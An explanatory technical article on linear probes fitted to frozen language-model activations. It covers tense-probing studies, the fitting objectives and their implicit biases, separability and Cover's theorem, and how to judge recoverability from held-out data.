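# Linear probes trained on model activations, and what it means for a label to be recoverable

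## What a linear probe is and what is concluded from it

A linear probe is a linear model that predicts a label from the internal activity of a neural network. The researcher records the numbers that the network computes at one point for a set of inputs, without changing the network, and fits a linear classifier or linear regression to predict the labels from those numbers. If the predictions are also accurate on inputs not used in the fitting, the researcher concludes that the label is recoverable from the network's activity at that point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what neural networks represent.

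Tense makes a convenient example. Given the sentence "She drove her car", can one predict from the activity at some layer of a language model that the sentence is in the past tense? Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, put this question to two mid-sized models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with past, present and future as the possible answers. Their best probe for each model reached an F1 score of 1.0, the highest value there is. (F1 combines two shares: how many of the sentences that a classifier calls "past" are past, and how many of the past sentences it finds.)

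### The frozen model and its activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B), and each layer uses the vectors from the layer below to compute a new vector for every token. The *activation*, written h, is the vector the model computes at a given layer and position for a given input. In models of this size, it has several thousand entries, and the model has no labels for what individual entries represent.

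"She drove her car" yields one activation per token at every layer, so the researcher has to choose which to use. For a property of a single word, the obvious choice is the activation at that word. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models for dictionary forms and for grammatical features such as plural and past tense. They used the activation at the target word, or at its last token if the model had split the word. Tense can also spread over several words, as in "will have driven". Klerings and colleagues instead added up the activations of all N tokens in the sentence and divided the sum by √N. They report that this outperformed the other methods they tried, including the plain mean and the final token alone.

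Whether a probe succeeds can depend on which token position its activations come from. Most current language models process text from left to right, so the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "She will drive her car", the tense is not yet determined at "She". *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) reports the same effect for the type of a Greek sentence, which becomes clear only once a relative clause begins. Probes stayed at chance in every layer when they used activations from before that clause, but beat chance from the early layers on when they used activations from after it.

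The model is *frozen*, meaning that its weights don't change during the experiment. In practice, one can run each sentence through the model once, save the activations, and do the rest of the work on the saved vectors. Fitting changes only the probe's parameters, and no gradient, the signal by which training adjusts weights, reaches the model. If the model weren't frozen, fitting could add information about tense to the activations, and the probe would then recover that added information.

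### The labels

Each activation is paired with a *label* y, the value that the dataset records for that example. The *property* is what the researcher wants the label to measure, and the two can differ. In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) labeled the tense of each sentence "past" or "present" according to how an automatic parser had tagged its main verb. One author checked 200 test sentences by hand and found that 85% were labeled correctly. A probe trained on such data learns to predict the parser's tag, which usually but not always matches the actual tense.

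Human annotation is the older source of labels. Klerings and colleagues first took 692 single-verb sentences from PropBank, a corpus whose verbs are labeled for tense and aspect. Some combinations of tense and aspect were rare there, so the team asked GPT-4o for more sentences in a specified tense and used that tense as the label.

The second method, taking the label from how the input was made, gives cleaner labels when the experimenter controls the whole construction. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes probes on networks that encode short sequences of numbers. For the sequence 2 1 7 5 10 5, the correct output of the probe for the second position is 1, so no annotation is needed. In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), the labels are the hidden variables behind each artificial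 sentence, whose true values the experimenters know.

A label can also record what the model does. Barez and colleagues describe research on refusal that compares activations on prompts that make a model refuse with activations on matched prompts it should comply with. Similarly, one could have the model continue each sentence and label the sentence with the tense of the continuation, which may well differ from the sentence's own tense.

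### The probe

A *probe* is a function g with trainable parameters φ that takes an activation and returns a prediction of the label. The set of functions that g may become as φ varies is the *probe family*. For a linear probe that predicts classes, the function is

g(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a matrix with one row per class and one column per entry of h, and b is a vector with one number per class. Together W and b make up φ. Each row of W holds a weight for every entry of the activation. The probe multiplies entries by weights, adds up the products, adds the class's number from b, and so arrives at one score per class. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose the scores for past, present and future are 3, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the probe answers "past".

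The usual loss for such a probe is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the true label. In the example above, the loss is 0.17 if the true label is past and 3.17 if it is future, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Fitting the probe means searching for the W and b that minimize the average loss on the training examples.

For a quantity, such as the number of words in the sentence, the prediction is Wh + b, without the softmax. Li and Subramani used linear regression even for classes, with a target vector that has a 1 for the right class and a 0 for all others. Klerings and colleagues used the softmax version, which they called by its statistical name, multinomial logistic regression. They first subtracted the mean from the pooled activations.

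All of these are linear because the scores are weighted sums of the entries of h. The probe cannot multiply two entries together or let one entry affect a score only when another is large. The boundary it draws between two classes in the space of activations is always flat.

### Where the method comes from

The word "probe" in this sense goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked on image classifiers. They attached a separate linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to one layer after another, and compared these probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. They took care that the probes never influenced the network. Their labels were the image classes the network was trained to predict. On ResNet-50, an image network, the probe's error on validation images fell from 99% at the input to 31%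 at the last layer they list, decreasing at almost every step. They also noted that the method is not limited to the network's own task. It can be used to ask whether "information about factor ____" is present in a given part of the model, with any label in the blank.

Language researchers had used such classifiers slightly earlier, without calling them probes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, suggests that the first such studies were one by Gupta and colleagues and one by Köhn (2015), *What's in an Embedding?*. Both trained classifiers on word embeddings that give each word the same vector in every sentence. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight instead used the hidden states of a translation system to try to predict several properties, including tense.

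Conneau and colleagues made tense one of ten standard tasks for sentence vectors. Their tense dataset has 100,000 sentences for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing, split evenly between past and present tense. No form of the target verb appears in more than one set, so a classifier cannot succeed by memorising that "drove" is past. They also stated the inference that most later work has followed. If the classifier succeeds, they wrote, "it means that the pre-trained encoder is storing readable tense information" in its vectors.

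### What the reported number depends on

Belinkov analyzes that inference by first listing the components of a probing experiment. The original model f maps an input to an output and was trained on the original dataset, D_O. The probe g is used with a probing dataset, D_P, which pairs inputs with labels for the property. With a performance measure, PERF, the result of the experiment is PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P). Papers tend to report this result as a fact about f alone, but changing any of the components can change it.

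A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the model was trained and how it builds its sentence vectors, as the tense scores of Conneau and colleagues show. Their probe was a small non-linear one, but the point also applies to linear probes. They trained the same recurrent architecture on different tasks. Its sentence vectors gave 88.6% accuracy on tense after training on English–German translation, and 79.7% after training on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The probe and the probing dataset were also the same, so the nine-point difference comes from D_O. They then kept the second training task but formed the sentence vector from the largest value in each dimension across the hidden states, instead of from the last state, and accuracy rose from 79.7% to 86.7%.

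Changing the probe can make less difference. When Li and Subramani predicted a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), a small non-linear network was slightly more accurate than the linear probe at most depths. The composition of the probing dataset, D_P, also affects accuracy. Their linear probes identified English inflections with an accuracy of roughly 0.9 to 1.0 across the layers, and most of the errors were on rare categories, such as superlatives and uncommon verb forms. A dataset with more superlatives would presumably have given lower accuracy for the same models.

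A probe that gives the true tense a probability of 51% on every sentence of a two-tense test set has perfect accuracy, but its cross-entropy is 0.67, hardly better than the 0.69 it would get by giving each tense 50%. Alain and Bengio trained their probes to minimise cross-entropy but mostly reported classification error, and Klerings and colleagues reported F1 scores. Neither measure shows how confident the probes were. Anyone who writes that "the loss is low" therefore has to specify which loss they mean.

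### The inference

Belinkov imagines an experiment that ends with a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The number alone cannot settle it. He also complains that authors describe a good score as evidence of the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of a representation, often without a definition of any of these words. *Recoverable* is the term here, and it means predictable from the activation, on a stated distribution and to a stated expected loss, by some member of a stated probe family. With that word in place, the usual argument has four premises:

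1. The held-out loss is low. On sentences that served neither to fit the probe nor to choose between versions of it, the probe does well on average by the stated loss.
2. The held-out examples are independent draws from the stated distribution. Somebody has said which sentences the claim covers (English sentences with a single verb, for instance), and the test sentences are a random sample of those.
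3. The loss is low against a fitting baseline. The least demanding baseline ignores the activation and always guesses the commonest tense, which is right half the time on the balanced set of Conneau and colleagues.
4. The label measures the intended property. "Past" in the dataset goes with the past tense, and with nothing else that could do the probe's work for it.

*Conclusion:* the property is recoverable from this activation, by this probe family, on this distribution.

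People often add two stronger claims to this conclusion, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that the model *represents the property linearly*, meaning that tense, for example, varies along a fixed direction in its activations. Authors differ on how much more the phrase should require. The success of a linear probe shows that some weighted sum of the entries predicts the label, and whether this is enough to count as a linear representation depends on the definition used.

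The other claim is that the model *uses* the property, meaning that changing this information in the activation changes the model's output. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe would detect these too. Klerings and colleagues therefore treated their tense directions as only correlational evidence. To test whether the models relied on the directions, they separately added them to the activations during text generation and checked whether the tense changed.

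## How the probe is fitted: empirical risk minimisation

Statisticians call a probe's average loss on its training examples the *empirical risk*. With training activations h_1 to h_n and labels y_1 to y_n, the researcher looks for the φ that minimises

(1/n) Σ L(g(h_i; φ), y_i) + λ‖W‖²

Here L is the loss on a single example, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ ≥ 0 is a number the researcher picks. The second term penalises large weights and usually does not include b. When λ = 0, only the empirical risk remains.

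### Two losses and their gradients

With only two classes, past (y = 1) and present (y = 0), a single score s = W·h + b is enough, because a softmax over two scores depends only on their difference. The probability of "past" is then p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

Cross-entropy follows from this by maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the W and b under which the recorded labels would have been most probable. If the labels are independent of one another given the activations, their joint probability is a product, with a factor p_i for every past sentence and 1 − p_i for every present one. Take the logarithm, flip the sign and divide by n, and the result is

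−(1/n) Σ [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)]

which is the average binary cross-entropy. So the loss comes with a statistical assumption, namely that the log-odds of the label are a linear function of the activation. It assumes nothing about how the activations themselves are distributed.

When s changes, p changes at the rate p(1 − p), and after some cancelling the derivative of the loss with respect to s is just p − y. Since s changes with W at the rate h, the gradient of the whole objective with respect to W is

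(1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i) h_i + 2λW

or, for each example, predicted probability minus label, times activation. The gradient for b is the average of p_i − y_i. A past sentence with a predicted probability of 0.99 hardly affects the weights, while one with a probability of 0.01 pulls W towards its activation with almost full force. With more classes the formula holds for each row of W separately, where y is 1 if the row's class is the true one and 0 otherwise.

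For a quantity, such as sentence length, the usual loss is the squared error (W·h + b − y)². Maximum likelihood leads to it too, if the labels scatter around the prediction with Gaussian noise of constant size. No iterative search is necessary in this case. Subtract the averages from the activations and labels, so that b drops out, and stack the activations as the rows of a matrix H. Setting the gradient to zero then gives the ridge regression solution

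W = (HᵀH + nλI)⁻¹ Hᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. Labels of 0 and 1 can't have Gaussian noise, so for classes this is a convenience without the statistical backing. Its predictions may fall below 0 or exceed 1, though they can still rank the classes well.

### What convexity buys

Both objectives are convex in W and b, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph never runs below the graph. Squared error is convex in the score s, and so is cross-entropy, since its second derivative p(1 − p) is never negative. Because s is linear in W and b, both losses are also convex in W and b, and averaging them over examples and adding λ‖W‖² preserves convexity.

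The probe's objective is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one, which Alain and Bengio mention as a practical advantage of their probes. Once the optimiser has converged, no other W and b give a lower value of the objective on the training examples, whereas a small neural network might reach a better fit from a different random start. If a tense probe's training loss stays at 0.6, the optimiser may have stopped too early, λ may be too large, or there may be no weighted sum of the activations that predicts the label well. Looking at the size of the gradient tests the first explanation, and lowering λ tests the second.

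Convexity guarantees neither that a minimum exists nor that there is only one. For probes on language models, both guarantees often fail.

### Four activations

In a small example with two-entry activations, (2, 1) and (1, 2) have label 1, and (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have label 0. At W = (0, 0) and b = 0, every predicted probability is one half, so the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

The errors p − y are −0.5 for the two examples with label 1 and +0.5 for the other two. Multiplying them by the activations and averaging gives a gradient of (−0.5, −0.5) for W. The errors sum to zero, so the gradient for b is 0. One full gradient step of size 1, without a penalty, gives W = (0.5, 0.5) and b = 0. The scores are then 1.5 for both examples with label 1 and −0.5 for both with label 0, so the probe classifies all four correctly, with a loss of 0.338.

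Multiplying W by 10 changes the scores to 15 and −5 and lowers the loss to about 0.003. The boundary between the classes and the predicted labels stay the same, but the predicted probabilities move closer to 0 and 1. Each further multiplication by 10 brings the loss closer to zero, but no finite W reaches it.

The same happens with any *linearly separable* training set, one where some W and b put every example on the correct side. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof for probes without an offset. Moving a little in the direction of separating weights lowers the loss on every example, so the gradient is never zero. It would have to be zero at a minimum, so the loss has no minimum.

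With squared loss, by contrast, W = (0.25, 0.25) and b = 0.25 give predictions of exactly 1 and 0 on the same four examples, and larger weights would overshoot.

Separability is no curiosity of small examples, since Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, a study of logistic probes, found it in most of the layers they tested. They add the penalty partly for this reason: as long as both classes are present, any λ above zero restores a finite solution. For the four activations, the penalised solution has two equal weights and an offset of the same size with the opposite sign:

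| λ | W | b | probability of the true label | cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.82, 0.82) | −0.82 | 0.84 | 0.178 |
| 0.01 | (1.68, 1.68) | −1.68 | 0.97 | 0.034 |
| 0.001 | (2.62, 2.62) | −2.62 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

All three probes have the same boundary, so training loss can differ even when the activations and their classifications are the same. Here, the losses of 0.178 and 0.005 differ only because of λ.

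### Where gradient descent goes without a penalty

Soudry and colleagues proved that, for separable data and a small enough step size, the direction of W converges to that of the *maximum-margin* separator even as W keeps growing. This separator is the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training example, and a support vector machine (SVM) computes the same one. The unpenalised objective has no explicit term for the margin or the length of W.

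This happens because the error p − y of a correctly classified example shrinks exponentially as its score moves away from 0. With W = (5, 5) and b = 0, the examples at score −5 have errors some 22,000 times as large as those at score 15. The examples nearest the boundary therefore dominate the gradient, and the boundary moves away from them. Here it ends up halfway between the classes, on the line where the two entries add up to 1, about 1.41 from all four points.

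The direction of W converges very slowly. After t steps, W is roughly the maximum-margin vector times log t, and for almost all datasets the error in direction shrinks only as 1/log t, while the loss shrinks as 1/t. Halving the error in direction therefore requires squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million, while the loss falls by a factor of about a thousand. The direction may still be changing when the training loss appears to have converged, so stopping after 500 steps gives a different direction from stopping after 50,000.

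Validation loss doesn't reliably show when to stop training, either. If the maximum-margin separator misclassifies a validation example, the probability given to the wrong label approaches 1 as the weights grow, and the validation loss eventually rises without limit. In an image network trained by Soudry and colleagues, validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They recommend monitoring the error. But the rise in loss matters for a claim about cross-entropy, because the predicted probabilities have become worse.

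Gradient descent treats the offset b as a weight on an extra entry that always equals 1, so the limit is the maximum-margin boundary in that extended space, which in general isn't quite the SVM's boundary. The two boundaries are the same for the four activations.

A different optimiser can converge to a different separator. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam, a popular method that scales the step for each weight separately, tends towards a separator that maximises the margin when the size of W is measured by its largest entry instead of its length. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) adds that this limit can change, depending on the dataset, when Adam uses one example per step. So "we trained a logistic probe with Adam" doesn't fully specify the probe's direction unless there was also a penalty and the optimiser converged.

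### Many directions with the same loss

If each of the four activations gets a third entry equal to the sum of the first two, they become (2, 1, 3), (1, 2, 3), (−1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −1). The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) produce the scores 1.5 and −0.5, as before, and so do the weights (0, 0, 0.5). The two weight vectors are perpendicular, but they have the same loss on these four examples, whichever loss function is used. They produce different scores on new activations whose third entry is not the sum of the first two. For (2, 1, −3), the first gives 1.5 and the second gives −1.5.

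If there are n activations with d entries each, and d is larger than n, then some nonzero vector v is perpendicular to all n activations, and adding any multiple of v to W leaves every training score unchanged. The weights of a tense probe trained only on the 692 PropBank sentences of Klerings and colleagues could have changed in thousands of independent directions without affecting the training loss.

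The penalty breaks the tie in favour of the shortest W. Among all weights that give the scores 1.5 and −0.5 in the example, the shortest are (1/6, 1/6, 1/3), which are nonzero in all three entries. Gradient descent without a penalty never moves W along v if it starts at zero, because each step adds a combination of training activations. For squared loss, it therefore also converges to the shortest W that fits best.

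Whether the shortest W is also the right one depends on the activations and can't be determined from the training examples. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that some directions that fit separable training data generalise well and others don't. This isn't a concern when reporting the probe's loss, but calling its W "the tense direction" is riskier, because part of that direction comes from the tie-break that selects the shortest W.

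λ can also turn the direction when there is no tie. Let λ become very large. The weights shrink towards zero, the probe predicts the same probability for every example, and the cross-entropy gradient becomes a multiple of the difference between the average activations of the two classes. W then points along that difference. At the other end, as λ approaches zero on separable data, the direction of W tends to the maximum margin. A logistic probe is thus a whole range of probes, and λ selects one of them.

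### Standardising the activations and choosing λ

If one entry of every activation is multiplied by 10, a weight one tenth the size gives the same output and adds a hundredth as much to the penalty. A penalised probe therefore tends to rely more on entries with large values. Many researchers *standardise* the activations first, subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Gao and colleagues compute both from the training examples only, so that the test data don't influence the fit. Afterwards they divide each fitted weight by its entry's standard deviation and adjust b, which gives an equivalent probe on the original activations.

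Standardising treats the scale of each entry as arbitrary. If an entry varies little because it is mostly noise, dividing by its small standard deviation amplifies the noise. Without a penalty, standardising would not change the predictions as long as the loss reached its minimum at finite weights, because W could undo the rescaling.

Activation scales differ a great deal between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the average variance per entry within each class and got about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. On raw activations, a penalty with λ = 1 would dominate the fit for the Llama model and have almost no effect for the Gemma model. The effect of λ also depends on how the loss is written. A λ of 10 on a loss summed over 1,000 examples is equivalent to a λ of 0.01 on the averaged loss, and some papers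 put λ/2 in front of the penalty, so a λ reported without these details is hard to interpret.

The standard way to choose λ is to try many values and keep the one that does best on validation data. Gao and colleagues try 100 values spread over six orders of magnitude, select the best by accuracy, and refit the probe on the training and validation data together. Compared with fixing λ at one over the number of training examples, tuning raised test accuracy at the best layer by an average of 3.1 percentage points across six language models and six datasets. The gain depended on the task. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on hate speech rose from 69.8% to 77.0%, but accuracy on statements about cities exceeded 99% with or without tuning.

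Choosing λ by its validation score assumes that the validation examples resemble those the probe will be used on. A validation score used to choose λ or the layer tends to overstate the probe's performance, so the reported score has to come from a third set. The λ with the best accuracy may not have the best cross-entropy.

Tuning also made the direction more stable. The team repeatedly dropped a fifth of the data, refitted the probe, and compared the resulting directions by the absolute value of their cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median similarity, averaged over layers, was 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 without. Since any two refits share most of their data, directions fitted to independent samples would probably be less similar.

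### Class weights and the threshold

At the minimum, the gradient for b is zero, so the average predicted probability of label 1 equals the share of training examples with that label. If 90% of the training sentences are in the past tense, the probe gives "past" an average probability of 90% across them. A researcher who doesn't want this can multiply each example's loss by a *class weight*, for instance 5 for present and 0.56 for past, so that the two tenses have equal total weight.

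Equal weighting makes sense if the tenses will be equally common in use, or if errors on the rare one are worse. But the outputs are then no longer the right probabilities for the original mix of sentences. If the log-odds are linear in the activation, then with plenty of data the weights only shift b, in this case by ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If they aren't, the direction of W may change too. On separable data without a penalty, class weights eventually stop mattering as training continues. With an exponential loss, for example, a weight of 9 has the same effect as lowering the example's score by 2.2, which becomes negligible as the scores grow without bound.

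A probe also needs a *threshold* to turn scores into labels. The default is a score of zero, or a probability of one half, which treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad and assumes the probabilities are accurate. Another option is the midpoint between the average scores of the two classes. *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026) reports that Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical classifier built from class means and covariances, and a related method both use this midpoint for equally common Gaussian classes with the same covariance. In the four-point example after one step, the midpoint is 0.5, so a new activation with a score of 0.3 would get label 1 under the default threshold and label 0 under the midpoint. Further training moves b until the two thresholds agree.

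The threshold affects accuracy but not cross-entropy or AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a random example with label 1 scores higher than a random one with label 0. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose AUROC because they were comparing logistic regression, whose scores center on zero, with a method whose raw scores don't, and no single threshold would have been fair to both. However, a probe with a perfect AUROC can still give useless probabilities.

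### The difference of class means

That other method involves no optimisation. It subtracts the mean of the activations with label 0 from the mean of those with label 1, so W = μ₁ − μ₀. In the four-point example this gives (2, 2), the same direction as every probe so far.

The two methods can give different classifiers when the entries of the activations are correlated within each class. Suppose the class means differ by (1, 0), both entries have a variance of 1 within each class, and their correlation is 0.8. The second entry has the same mean in both classes, so the difference of means gives it no weight. But it carries information about the noise in the first entry, so the best linear classifier subtracts 0.8 times the second entry from the first. If the classes are Gaussian and equally common, this improves accuracy from 69% to 80%.

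For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance Σ, the best direction is Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), the direction of Fisher's discriminant. Given enough data, logistic regression finds the same direction, because the quadratic terms in the log-odds cancel and leave a linear function of h. When there are fewer examples than entries in h, the estimated Σ has no inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker use (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). This direction runs from a discriminant at small λ to the difference of means at large λ. Ridge regression on labels of 0 and 1 gives exactly these directions.

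In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) argue for the difference of means. They imagine a model that represents truth and an unrelated feature along two directions that are not perpendicular. Logistic regression tilts W to cancel the unrelated feature's interference. This helps classification, but W no longer points along the truth direction, as the difference of means would. The argument holds only if the unrelated feature is equally common among true and false statements; otherwise it affects the difference of means too. It also assumes separable data and a logistic probe without a penalty, since a large λ largely removes the tilt.

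The difference of means is less accurate than logistic regression in some cases and about as accurate in others. Marks and Tegmark found the two about equally accurate on the larger Llama-2 models, but the difference of means did worse on the smallest. Gao and colleagues found it an average of 4.0 percentage points less accurate than the tuned logistic probe at the best layer. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, both methods scored over 99% on statements about cities, but on sarcasm the difference of means reached 82.7% and the logistic probe 90.9%. Averaged across layers, the difference-of-means directions were more stable than the logistic probe's, as one would expect from a method that only takes averages.

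## From a low training loss to a low loss on new examples

Fitting a probe minimises the empirical risk, but a claim of recoverability concerns the *population risk*, the expected loss on a new example from the stated distribution:

R(g) = E[L(g(h), y)]

Nobody can compute this number for English sentences, because it is an average over every sentence the claim covers. The *held-out loss* estimates it from examples not used to fit or choose the probe.

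The empirical risk of a fitted probe, which is its average loss on the training sentences, tends to be lower than its population risk. This is because the optimiser picked W and b for their low loss on exactly these sentences, including any accidental patterns in them. If someone had chosen W and b before seeing any data, the empirical risk would be a fair estimate of the population risk. When activations have several thousand entries, the empirical risk of a fitted probe can be close to zero even if the probe does no better than guessing on new sentences.

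### Fitting coin tosses

Suppose a researcher replaces each tense label with the result of a coin toss. The labels now have nothing to do with the sentences, so on average no probe can get more than half of them right on new sentences. Can a linear probe still classify the training set perfectly?

Thomas Cover worked out the answer in 1965. Take N points in d dimensions in *general position*, meaning that no d + 1 of them lie on a common hyperplane (in the plane, no three on a line). If the points have random binary labels, the chance that some hyperplane separates the two classes is

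2^(1−N) Σ C(N−1, k), summed from k = 0 to d

where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of N − 1. Levin (2026), in *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space*, gives the version for hyperplanes through the origin, where the sum stops at d − 1. The probe's offset b accounts for the extra term.

For four points in the plane, the sum is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 and the factor in front is 1/8, so a line can separate 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings give opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different ones.

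The proof adds one point at a time. A separable labelling of the first N points always extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways only if a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, and requiring that removes one dimension. So the count for N + 1 points in d dimensions is the count for N points in d dimensions plus the count for N points in d − 1. For example, three points in the plane have 8 separable labellings, and three points on a line have 6, because a single cut can't isolate the middle one. Four points in the plane therefore have 8 + 6 = 14.

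The formula is also the probability that N − 1 coin tosses give at most d heads, which makes large cases easy to work out. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries. With up to 4,097 examples there are at most 4,096 tosses, which can't give more than 4,096 heads, so every labelling is separable. With 8,194 examples, exactly half of the labellings are. The change is abrupt: about 98.5% of labellings are separable at 8,000 examples and about 1.2% at 8,400. (Levin writes that a hyperplane can handle almost any labelling of up to twice as many points as dimensions. That holds a little below the limit, but at the limit the share is one half.)

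Klerings and colleagues used 692 PropBank sentences, far fewer than even the first of these numbers. If the activations for these sentences are in general position, a linear probe can separate them under any two-way labelling, even a random one. An unpenalised probe can then reach a training loss arbitrarily close to zero, so a near-zero training loss is no evidence that the activations contain anything about the label.

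Some conditions make random labels harder to fit. Two copies of the same sentence have the same activation, so no probe can give them different labels. If all the activations lie in a subspace with 500 dimensions, then d is 500, however many entries each activation has. A hyperplane that separates random labels may also need very large weights, which a penalty λ discourages. A low training loss under a strong penalty is therefore better evidence than a low loss without one, though how much better is hard to say.

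### Separable training sets in practice

Gao and colleagues tested how often real training sets are separable, using six datasets at 28 layers each, or 168 combinations. For each combination, they standardised the training activations and fitted a linear SVM three times, each time with a very high penalty for training mistakes. They counted a combination as separable if at least one of the three fits made no mistakes on the training examples. By this measure, 152 combinations (90.5%) were separable, ranging from 22 of 28 layers on CounterFact, a set of true and false factual statements, to all 28 on a set of sarcastic and sincere headlines. As a check, they ran the perceptron, an older and simpler algorithm, for up to 2,000 passes through the data, and it found a separator in 144 combinations.

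A fair number of the SVM fits produced convergence warnings, and the team calls the test a diagnostic rather than a certificate. But a fit with no training mistakes is a separating hyperplane. Poor convergence could therefore make the test miss a separable layer, but could hardly make it count one that isn't separable, so 152 is more likely too low than too high. The standardising did not create the separability either. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* that this kind of shifting and rescaling leaves separability unchanged.

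The test used the real labels, so it can't distinguish separability due to the number of dimensions from separability due to information about the label. The accuracy on new examples gives a hint. On hate speech, a hyperplane could separate the training examples without error at 26 of the 28 layers, yet across the six models that Gao and colleagues studied, the tuned logistic probe scored only 74% to 79% on test examples at its best layer.

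### A guarantee from the training set alone

Learning theory can limit the gap between training and population performance without a test set. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, prove such a limit for V-information, the amount by which the best achievable cross-entropy falls when predictors from a family V may see the activation. Write I for its true value and Î for its value on the N training examples. Assume that the logarithm of the probability that any predictor in V gives to any label lies between −B and B. Then, for any δ below one half, the inequality

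|I − Î| ≤ 4 R_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

R_N is the *Rademacher complexity* of the family, which measures how well its members can fit random noise. To define it, we give each of the N examples a random sign, multiply a predictor's log probability for each example by that sign, and average the results. R_N is the expected value of the largest average that any predictor in V achieves. It is usually large for a family that can fit coin-toss labels, like the linear probes in Cover's count, unless something restricts the weights.

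Even ignoring R_N, the guarantee is weak at ordinary sample sizes. With N = 1,000, B = 5 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 10 × √(2 × 3.00 / 1,000), or about 0.77 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). A balanced binary label has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the true V-information must lie between 0 and 0.69. A margin of 0.77 rules out none of that range, and the guarantee holds with only 90% confidence. Reducing the second term to 0.05 nats would take about 240,000 examples.

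Xu and colleagues also work out both terms for linear regression with Gaussian noise and weights of length at most 1. If the activations and a single numerical label also have length at most 1, their formula gives a margin of about 1.0 nats at the same N and δ, which is more than the V-information can be in this case (at most 0.5 nats). Longer activations increase the margin roughly with the square of their length.

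Setting B = 5 assumes that no probe in the family gives a label a probability below 0.7%. Logistic probes with unlimited weights have no such minimum, so no finite B covers the whole family and the theorem doesn't apply. The bound is still useful as theory because it shows that the training estimate converges to the truth as N grows for a suitably restricted family, but it's of little use as an error bar.

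### Measuring on held-out examples

A held-out estimate is far more precise for the same number of examples. If a probe gets 90% of 1,000 independent test examples right, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points, which gives the usual 95% interval of about ±1.9 points. The number of entries in the activation doesn't appear in this calculation. The probe is fixed before testing, so the number of other functions that training could have produced doesn't matter.

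For cross-entropy, the standard error of the average test loss is the standard deviation of the individual losses divided by √N. If that standard deviation is 0.5 nats, 1,000 test examples give a 95% interval of about ±0.03 nats. This interval can be less reliable for overconfident probes, because a single mistake with a loss of 20 nats raises the average by 0.02, and a test set might by chance contain none of these rare mistakes.

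The usual confidence interval for accuracy is also unreliable near 100%. If a probe makes no mistakes on 100 sentences, the estimated standard error of its accuracy is zero, but its true error rate could still be as high as 3%, since a probe with that error rate would make no mistakes on 100 sentences about one time in twenty.

These intervals apply to one fitted probe. A different training sample would have produced a different probe, and a claim about the method should also account for that variation. Gao and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on five random splits. On CounterFact, the test accuracy of the tuned probe at its selected layer had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.3 points across splits, depending on the model.

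### Test examples that are not new

All of this assumes that the test examples are independent of the training examples and of each other. Near-duplicates are the simplest violation. Two headlines that differ only by a comma have nearly the same activation and will usually get the same prediction. If a probe has only memorised its training labels, and a fifth of the test sentences have near-copies in the training set with the same labels, it can get all of those right and half of the rest, for an accuracy of 60%. The remedy is to find duplicates before splitting the data, and either delete them or keep each group of near-copies on one side of the split.

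Word-level labels have a version of this problem that is harder to notice. If "cats" occurs in 50 training sentences and 10 test sentences, a probe for plural nouns can succeed on those test sentences by recognising the word "cats", without finding anything it shares with other plural nouns such as "horses". Splitting the data by word type instead of by sentence prevents this, because all sentences with "cats" then go to the same side. Conneau and colleagues did this with the verbs in their tense dataset.

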